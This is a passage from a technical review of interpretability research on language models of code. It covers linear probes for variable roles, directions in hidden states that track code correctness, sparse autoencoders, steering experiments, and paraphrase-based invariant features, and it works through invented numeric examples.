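| `position` | stepper: moves through a predictable series | 1, 2, 3 |
| `total` | gatherer: accumulates individual values | 5, 8, 16 |
| `cheapest` | most-wanted holder: keeps the best value so far | 5, 3, 3 |

The updates to `position` and `total` both use a plus sign, so you can't tell their roles apart from the operator alone. But `position` always grows by 1, while `total` grows by the next price.

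The computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi, in *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, defines a variable's role by the succession of values it takes and how new values relate to other variables, regardless of what the program uses the variable for. For example, a stepper is still a stepper if it only appears in debugging messages. Ten roles cover 99% of the variables in beginners' programs, and Vasson and colleagues use a later list of eleven.

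Sajaniemi developed the roles for people, long before today's language models, so nobody chose them to suit a probe. In *Roles of Variables in Experts’ Programming Knowledge*, Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005) asked 13 professional programmers who had never heard of the roles to group 30 variables by similarity. The roles were easy to find in the groupings, although the programmers sometimes disagreed about which behaviours were alike. A role can also depend on the reader. If a variable runs through the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, a mathematician who knows the sequence may see a stepper, while a beginner sees a gatherer.

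A variable's role is part of a program's behaviour, but it doesn't determine what the program does. In the summing function `total_price`, `total` is a gatherer. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign breaks the function, but `total` is still a gatherer. Conversely, `return sum(item_prices)` does the same job as the original function without a gatherer. A probe that classified every role correctly could therefore miss a serious bug or treat two equivalent programs differently.

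### Labels, models and edits

Vasson and colleagues collected 126,926 source files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and wrote rules that assign roles to variables without running the code. They identified a most-wanted holder, for example, mainly by a comparison that decides whether to replace the current value. They assigned at least one role to about 1.7 million of the 3.5 million variables.

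A human annotator labelled 660 of the variables without seeing the rules' labels, and agreed with 85.5% of the roles the rules had assigned. The rules found only 67.8% of the roles the annotator identified. The sample deliberately included variables whose roles the rules were likely to miss, so these figures don't describe the whole collection. But some variables not labelled with a role evidently do have it, which probably makes the probes look worse than they are.

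The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each role, the researchers trained linear probes at four layers of each model and ran three tests:

1. **Matched pairs.** Each of 4,238 pairs contains a variable with the role and a variable from another program without that label. The two share a programming language and have similar surroundings, such as the number of loops. Ruby, with only 53 files, is not in the tests.
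2. **Renaming.** In 100 pairs per role, a neutral name replaces both variables' names wherever they occur.
3. **Role-changing edits.** Each of 1,698 pairs contains a program and an edited version in which the variable has lost its role. Changing `total += result` to `total = result`, for instance, makes `total` hold only the latest result.

Language models reviewed the edits, but nobody ran the edited programs to confirm the change. The models accepted 330 of the 333 cases in the last batch. Their input included the proposed labels, which may have biased them toward accepting.

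The study also tests sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. These numbers are called features, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable concept. An autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state approximately by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per feature, weighted by the feature's value $f_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

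Here $b$ is a constant vector. Vasson and colleagues trained probes on the original states, the rebuilt states and the 64 most useful features. They also tried the best single feature.

### How well the probes recognised roles

For the matched pairs, the score is AUROC, which Silva and colleagues call AUC. For the edits, it is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than its edited version, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

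| Input to the probe | Matched pairs, AUROC | Edits, paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Rebuilt hidden state | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| One feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

*Ranges across the five models.*

A classifier that saw only short strings of characters from the code had a paired accuracy of 0.750 on the edits, because many edits leave obvious traces, such as a missing `+=`. The probes scored 6 to 13 percentage points above that baseline, and this margin is the evidence that the hidden states contain more than character patterns. A better text classifier might narrow the margin, since the role labels come from rules applied to the text. Vasson and colleagues also did not reassign the meanings of instructions as Jin and Rinard did, so the probes may have computed some of the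 roles themselves.

The probes on rebuilt states did about as well on the edits as the text classifier, so the autoencoders apparently lost much of the information that set the hidden states apart from plain text.

The label given to a single feature can mislead. One feature in Gemma 3 4B is described as "boolean data types" and responds to values such as `True`. On matched pairs, it seemed excellent at finding one-way flags (two-valued variables that change at most once), with an AUROC of 0.949. On the role-changing edits, its AUROC was 0.354, worse than guessing. The feature probably detects true-or-false values, which remain when an edit allows the flag to change back.

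Renaming the variable lowered the hidden-state probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, so the new names did remove the clue. However, the other names and the comments stayed the same, and the new names were neutral rather than misleading. The result shows that the probes depend little on one variable's name, but not that they are independent of surface form.

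The probes recognised gatherers and one-way flags well in all four programming languages, but their AUROC for steppers ranged from 0.682 in JavaScript to 0.972 in Python. Inaccurate labels may partly explain this range, because the rules missed many steppers in the human check.

### Good ranking, poor classification

A probe needs a threshold to decide whether a variable has a role. Vasson and colleagues set the thresholds on separate matched pairs and kept them fixed. At those thresholds, the probes still assigned the removed role to 68–71% of the edited programs, even though they scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81–88% of pairs.

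These invented scores, with a threshold of 0, show how both results can be true:

| Program | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Every original scores higher than its edited version, so paired accuracy is 100%. But three of the four edited versions score above 0, so they keep the label. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave only one error. No threshold would eliminate every error, because the edited version of A scores higher than the original of C.

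The edited programs probably score high because so much of the original code remains. After `total += result` becomes `total = result`, the variable still starts at zero, is still called `total`, and still changes inside a loop. The threshold came from comparing gatherers with ordinary variables that are not gatherers, and few of those variables resemble a gatherer this closely.

The information may be present even when the threshold is badly placed. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score in the table would leave the AUROC unchanged but give all eight programs the label. They trained probes on English to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. When they tested these probes on other languages, the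 ranking stayed useful but the predicted probabilities became less accurate. Training on a mixture of languages reduced the calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual success rates, by 38–69%.

A probe's ranking of answers can also survive changes of style in ordinary prose. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook language. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 when the answers were rewritten in three other styles. But the raw scores were severely miscalibrated, so users could not treat them as probabilities of being correct.

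Retraining the role probes with edited programs among the negative examples might therefore help. A high paired accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because it only compares programs that are identical apart from the edit, and someone checking a single unfamiliar program has no original version to compare it with.

The probes' labels allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of edit. The reported accuracies imply that the probes assigned the role to at least 90% of the original programs, and that this share fell by 22 to 27 percentage points after edits that removed the role. Renaming changed the label for only 10.8% of the variables that had the role. The two tests used different sets of programs, but removing a role seems to change at least twice as large a share of the labels as renaming the variable, often while altering less text. This is what we would expect if the hidden states represent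 something about behaviour.

### Where to read the hidden state

The probes read each hidden state at an extra mention of the variable, which the researchers inserted after the statement of interest, as in this example:

```python
# Original
total += result
print(total)

# Edited
total = result
print(total)
```

The two programs are identical up to and including the first `total`, at the start of the first line. Because the model processes code from left to right, its states at that point are the same for both programs at every layer. The difference vector there is therefore zero, and any probe gives both programs the same score.

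Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes for three reading positions at one layer of each model:

| Reading position | Paired accuracy on the edits |
|---|---|
| The variable itself | 0.495–0.594 |
| End of the statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| Inserted mention | 0.856–0.920 |

Accuracy at the variable itself is close to 0.5 because identical hidden states produce ties. It can exceed 0.5 when an edit changes earlier text, such as the condition `price < cheapest` before `cheapest = price`. If a fifth of the edits did this and the probe ranked 85% of those correctly, overall accuracy would be 0.57. Reading the hidden state at the end of the statement recovers most of the sensitivity without inserting anything, so the extra mention doesn't explain the whole effect.

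A before-and-after comparison can miss the effect of a meaning-changing edit if it uses hidden states from the wrong position. The cosine similarity at the first `total` would be 1 because the model has not yet processed the edit, so it would not be evidence of invariance. The researcher should compare hidden states at a token that comes after both the edit and the code that determines the property of interest. It also helps if that token is the same in both versions, as it was in the type-prediction prompts and is in `print(total)`.

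TokDrift's reading position often does not meet the first of these conditions, because a renamed variable can appear before the loop that makes it a gatherer. Even very high similarity at that position could not show that the model recognises the same gatherer in both programs.

Reading the hidden state at the very end of a program doesn't always work either. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B short English texts in which someone moves objects between boxes, ending with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Linear probes on the last token's state predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12.

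The model had apparently gathered the contents of the box it was asked about, without keeping a full record of the boxes. If models process code in a similar way, the hidden state at a program's last token may contain little information about a variable that the next line doesn't use. The inserted `print(total)` may help partly because it makes that variable relevant.

Another option is to put the program in the prompt twice and take the hidden states from the second copy, where every token can attend to all of the first. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) found that repetition made models better at labelling individual words in English text, and usually helped more than letting the models attend to later tokens. But they fine-tuned the models to use the repetition, so an unmodified model may benefit less.

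### Steering the roles in new code

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether they could control which variable roles appear in the code a model writes. They gave the three Gemma models short Python problems, each with three tests, and steered the models with directions from the sparse autoencoders. To encourage a role, they added a feature's direction to the hidden state at every new token. To suppress a role, they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer add anything to the hidden state along that direction.

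Suppression often removed the role from the program, but it rarely left a program that worked:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed | Passed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

In many cases the role probably disappeared because the intervention damaged the program. For the stepper features in Gemma 3 4B, only 11 of 48 program pairs were free of syntax errors both before and after suppression. When the researchers counted only role changes in programs that passed the tests, the chosen directions did better than random autoencoder directions by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for suppression and 0.9 to 1.9 points for encouragement, but all six differences were compatible with zero.

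In one example that the researchers selected, steering towards a most-wanted holder replaced a function that just returned 0 with a working search for the most frequent item. But all six cases they drew at random failed their tests. Two other repaired programs passed without containing the role that the steering was meant to produce, so the role can't explain those repairs.

Another experiment limited steering to strengths that did not reduce the number of correct programs on a set of practice problems. In 10 of 11 combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. In the remaining combination, the probe's direction produced a most-wanted holder in three of five programs, and the autoencoder's direction did so in four. Only one program passed with either direction, the same as with a random direction.

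These results are weak evidence against the idea that models use information about roles. The unsteered models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems, so there were few working programs to preserve. Suppressing a gatherer in a program that needs a sum also forces the model to find another method, such as Python's built-in `sum`. And the probes measured what a model represents about existing code, whereas the steering was meant to change how it writes new code.

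A more direct test would change only the hidden state, not the program. For the loop over the prices 5, 3 and 8, one could edit the state at `print(total)` so that it represents `total` as holding only the latest value, then ask the model what the program prints. If the model uses its representation of the variable's role, its answer should change from 16 to 8.

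## Seeded bugs and refactored code: searching for a direction that tracks correctness

Vasson and colleagues' role probes usually scored a program above its edited copy, but misjudged most of the copies individually. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with directions in hidden states meant to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks, a direction fitted to working programs and copies with a seeded bug told new pairs of this kind apart 83.3% of the time. But it picked the correct program from four candidate solutions only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

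Correctness depends on the task as well as on what the program does. The summing function with the minus sign is wrong if the task is to add up prices, but right if it is to return the negative of their sum. Correctness doesn't depend on surface form, so a direction that tracked it across tasks and coding styles would be good evidence that the model represents code meaning independently of surface form.

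Hidden states can predict correctness even before there is a program to evaluate. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a model's hidden state before it had written any code to predict whether it would solve a task. The AUC was 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. Such a probe may only detect which tasks are easy. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing programs written for the same task.

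### Two ways to build a direction

Both methods start with pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. The mean difference is the average hidden state of the correct programs minus that of the incorrect ones. Lucchetti and Guha also used it to build their steering vector.

The other method uses PCA. It subtracts the average difference vector from each pair's difference vector, then finds the first principal component, the direction along which the results vary most. PCA doesn't determine which end of this direction means "correct", so the researchers choose the end that works for most labelled examples.

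In this invented case, the first entry of the hidden state reflects correctness and the second reflects formatting.

| Pair | Correct minus incorrect | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 6) | (1, 6) |
| B | (3, −6) | (1, −6) |
| C | (1, 6) | (−1, 6) |
| D | (1, −6) | (−1, −6) |

The mean difference is (2, 0), which points along correctness and gives the correct program the higher score in all four pairs. The first principal component is (0, 1), because the second entry in the last column varies much more than the first. It ranks pairs A and C correctly and the other two wrongly, which is no better than guessing. Subtracting the average also removes the part of the correctness difference that all four pairs share.

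The mean difference also includes anything that usually accompanies correctness. If the correct programs were also formatted more compactly, the average might be (2, 6), and the direction would mostly measure formatting. This could easily happen with the pairs that Ribeiro and colleagues started from, because the correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one is a language model's failed attempt. In one pair, the reference solution is a one-line list comprehension, while the failed attempt is a loop with a long variable name. If such differences are common, the mean difference will partly measure whether the code came from the benchmark or the language model.

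### Which choices matter depends on the benchmark

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess, Devanbu and Nadi, 2025) used PCA to find a direction that identified correct code better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence. At best, it picked the right program out of four 41–63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The 2026 study tested whether this result depended on the particular method. It covered 576 combinations of construction, reading position, prompt wording, fitting data, benchmark and model. The four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the benchmarks are BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, and the simpler HumanEval.

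No combination was best for both benchmarks and all four models. The mean difference generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but the best place to read the hidden state changed. These are the accuracies for a mean-difference direction with prompts that contain only the task and the code:

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the program's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
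| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

*Ranges across the four models. Guessing gives 25%.*

Ribeiro and colleagues used analysis of variance to divide the variation in accuracy among the choices and their combinations. For directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the benchmark alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation, but the benchmark and its combinations with other choices together accounted for about 47%. Average accuracy was therefore similar on the two benchmarks, but different choices produced high accuracy on each. Reading position alone also accounted for less than 1%, because its opposite effects on the two benchmarks cancelled out, but its combination with the benchmark accounted for 12%.

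The programs used to fit the direction mattered most on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy there was 52% with BigCodeBench's own pairs, 35% with pairs from another set of Python problems, and 22% with pairs from tasks a language model made up. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%. Some combinations on BigCodeBench scored as low as 9.5%. A direction unrelated to correctness should score about 25%, so these directions must have picked up something more common in the incorrect candidates.

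### Seeding bugs and then refactoring them

The original pairs differ in algorithm, structure and naming as well as in correctness. To isolate the bug, Ribeiro and colleagues made incorrect programs from the reference solutions:

1. **Seed a bug.** One of 20 operators makes a small edit, such as replacing `+` with `-`, changing a constant, deleting a statement, or removing a condition. The tool infers types first, so that it doesn't try to subtract strings, for example, which would simply crash the program.
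2. **Run the tests.** An edited program, called a mutant, stays in the data only if it fails. This left 27,928 mutants from BigCodeBench and 4,566 from HumanEval.
3. **Refactor the mutant.** Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrites it in a different form and is told to preserve its behaviour.
4. **Run the tests again.** The refactored mutant stays only if it fails in the same way as before. This left 9,585 for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

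Seeding a bug changes the program's meaning while leaving its surface form almost intact. Refactoring the mutant changes its surface form while keeping its behaviour the same, as far as the tests can tell. For the line that adds a price to the total, the versions could look like this:

| | Original form | Refactored |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `total = total + price` | `s += x` (not in the study) |
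| With a bug | `total = total - price` | `s -= x` |

The study never refactors the correct program, so all of its code in Qwen's style is buggy. A direction fitted to these data could therefore track that style rather than correctness.

### Spotting a seeded bug and judging a solution

Ribeiro and colleagues fitted mean-difference directions to two sets of controlled pairs, one with only plain mutants and one that also had refactored mutants. They tested each direction on new pairs of the same kind and on choosing among four candidates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over models, prompts and reading positions.

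| Pairs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench: new pairs / four candidates | HumanEval: new pairs / four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts | – / 56.7 | – / 52.8 |
| Reference solutions and mutants | 83.3 / 19.6 | 71.6 / 47.6 |
| Same, with refactored mutants added | 81.7 / 19.0 | 71.1 / 48.5 |

The two tests have different chance levels, since guessing between a solution and one mutant would be right half the time. Even so, on BigCodeBench the direction detects seeded bugs in tasks it wasn't fitted on but doesn't help choose among independently written solutions. On HumanEval, it does almost as well as the direction fitted to failed attempts.

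A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason. By default, the researchers fitted each direction to one mutant per task from a tenth of the tasks, about 114 pairs for BigCodeBench and 14 for HumanEval. Using every mutant of those tasks raised accuracy on new pairs to 85.9% and 78.4%, but hardly changed accuracy on the four candidates.

The choice of layer explains part of the failure. The layer that best separates solutions from mutants is not the best for ranking BigCodeBench's candidates. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even the best layer reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction fitted to failed attempts.

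Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a copy with a seeded bug is a different problem from judging the correctness of an independently written one, which may use another algorithm. Adding refactored mutants didn't help, so they doubt that the only problem was too little variety in the pairs' surface form. They also acknowledge that seeded bugs may not resemble the mistakes models make, and cite earlier work in which bug detectors trained on artificial bugs did poorly on real ones.

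Another possibility is that the original direction did well partly because it picked up differences in authorship. If the correct candidate among the four is the reference solution, as it is in the fitting pairs, a direction that tracks the style of reference solutions will do well. Fitting a direction to mutants can't capture this style, because a mutant has the same author as its original. This explanation would also fit the advantage of averaging over tokens on BigCodeBench, since averaging can bring out a faint difference in style spread over the whole program.

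Accuracy below 25% needs a further explanation. A seeded bug often makes code look odd, so the direction may partly measure how natural or familiar the code is to the model. A language model's failed attempt can look natural, so it might outscore a reference solution written in a less usual style. HumanEval's reference solutions, however, have been public since 2021, and the models probably saw them in training, which would raise those solutions' scores. This explanation is speculative, but one could test it by having language models write both the correct and incorrect candidates.

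The refactored mutants provide some evidence that the direction doesn't depend on surface form. In the comparisons where accuracy was clearly above chance, adding these mutants changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points. A more direct test would refactor the correct programs too, and check that both correct versions score higher than both versions with the bug. Another useful test would keep the code fixed and change the task. If the prompt asks for the negative of the sum, the minus-sign version should now score higher.

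### Invariant features: using paraphrases as a yardstick

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) uses rewrites of ordinary sentences to find which directions to ignore, which neither the mean difference nor PCA does. Its data has 1,400 groups, each with an original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is a question about which language holds official status there, and one of the sentences with a different meaning is about the national currency.

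For each variant, they calculated the difference vector *d* from the original sentence at the last token. They then looked for directions *v* along which changes in meaning move the hidden state a lot and paraphrases move it little:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{\text{average of } (v \cdot d)^2 \text{ over meaning changes}}{\text{average of } (v \cdot d)^2 \text{ over paraphrases}}$$

Suppose the four difference vectors for pairs A to D came from changes in meaning, and that paraphrases produced (0.5, 6), (0.5, −6), (−0.5, 6) and (−0.5, −6). The squared first entries average 5 for the meaning changes and 0.25 for the paraphrases, a ratio of 20. The squared second entries average 36 for both, a ratio of 1. This method therefore picks the first entry, which paraphrases hardly affect, whereas PCA picked the second because it varies most.

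Dasgupta and colleagues kept the 32 directions with the highest ratios. They call the part of a hidden state that lies along these directions its invariant component, and the rest its nuisance component. In nine models, about 98–99% of the squared distance between the average states of two groups lay in the invariant component. But they fitted the directions separately for each group, using only ten meaning-changing sentences. These give ten difference vectors, which span at most ten directions, so the data can't have determined all 32.

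To test whether the model uses the invariant component, they replaced it with the same component from another sentence and let the model continue. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the KL divergence:

| Source of the new component | Invariant component replaced | Nuisance component replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Same group, different meaning | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |

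*Ranges across the nine models.*

Replacing the invariant component had a much larger effect when the new component came from a sentence with a different meaning than when it came from a paraphrase. But the method chooses directions along which paraphrases barely move the hidden state, so swapping in a paraphrase's component was bound to make only a small edit. A fairer test would compare edits of equal length. The nuisance component evidently matters too, because swapping in a paraphrase's nuisance component changed the output more than swapping in its invariant component. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance component probably still contains some meaning.

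### Invariant atoms: one set of directions for every sentence

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, looked for directions that work across all groups. They used 64,093 sentences, again in 1,400 groups, and seven models. For each model they trained 256 shared directions, which they call atoms. The atoms have to rebuild the difference vector for any change in meaning while responding as little as possible to paraphrases:

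$$\lVert d_{\text{change}} - A\alpha \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert A^\top d_{\text{paraphrase}} \rVert^2$$

The columns of *A* are the atoms, *α* contains their coefficients, of which at most 32 are nonzero, and *w* weights the penalty. Another term keeps the atoms roughly perpendicular. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs difference vectors instead of hidden states and uses the paraphrases to determine what to ignore.

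The main measure, selectivity, is the squared response to meaning changes divided by the squared response to paraphrases.

| Directions | Selectivity across seven models |
|---|---|
| Atoms | 1.05–2.05 |
| Atoms trained without the paraphrase penalty | 0.58–1.02 |
| PCA | 0.58–0.93 |
| Random | 0.57–0.86 |

Random directions measure movement of any kind, so their scores below 1 indicate that paraphrases moved the hidden states further than changes in meaning did. By distance alone, these models would seem to track wording more than meaning. Along the atoms, changes in meaning produced more movement than paraphrases did, though only barely in the weakest model, and this result mostly held for groups of sentences that were absent from training. The atoms leave about half of the squared length of the difference vectors unexplained.

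Ahtesham and Zhong tested causation with 500 pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and a changed version with a different meaning. They expressed the difference vector in atoms, subtracted those atoms from the changed sentence's hidden state, and checked whether the model's next-token prediction moved back towards the original's. The KL divergence between the two predictions fell by a median of 7–29%, depending on the model. Adding the atoms to the original sentence's state similarly moved its prediction towards the changed sentence's. Edits of the same length with unused atoms changed the divergence by less than 1%, as did nearly all edits that used the right atoms in scrambled amounts.

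The controls show that the particular combination of atoms matters. But that combination approximates the actual difference between the two hidden states, so adding it should move the prediction in the right direction even if other vectors could approximate the difference equally well. A PCA reconstruction of the same difference vector would be a better control. The individual atoms are also only partly reproducible. Across five training runs with the same starting point, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.66–0.77, and the study didn't try different starting points for this comparison.

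### Carrying the method over to code

An equivalent study of code would need many meaning-preserving rewrites and many meaning-changing edits of each program. Ribeiro and colleagues' mutants could supply the meaning-changing edits, but the correct programs would also have to be refactored. Refactored programs are easier to check than paraphrases because they can be tested, but they would still need care, since 23 of the 39 rules Hort and colleagues examined could change what a function did. A faulty rewrite would be especially harmful because the training penalty would make the atoms less sensitive to a change in behaviour that they should represent.

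The method may work poorly on small edits. The atoms responded well to negation, with selectivity between 1.69 and 4.82 in the six models with separate results, but selectivity was only 0.49–0.68 for changes of entity, such as asking about whales instead of dolphins. Many bugs are more like entity changes, since they replace one variable, constant or operator with another.

The reading position would also need to change, because Ahtesham and Zhong read the last token of sentences cut off at 64 tokens, and many programs are longer. Each version could end with the same function call, for the same reason that Vasson and colleagues inserted an extra mention of the variable.

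The results on BigCodeBench suggest that tests on new pairs of the same kind aren't enough. The researchers should also hold out whole rewrite families and whole types of bug, then test the atoms on pairs of solutions by different authors. The two solutions in a pair should differ little along the atoms if they behave alike, and clearly if they don't.

Code would allow a stricter causal test than sentences, because a program's output is exact. Given the prices 3 and 5, the summing function returns 8, and the version with the minus sign returns −8. Adding the atoms for that edit to the original program's hidden state should change the model's predicted output from 8 to −8. The same atoms should have the same effect in the renamed function `f`, and should change 9 to −9 when the prices are 2 and 7.
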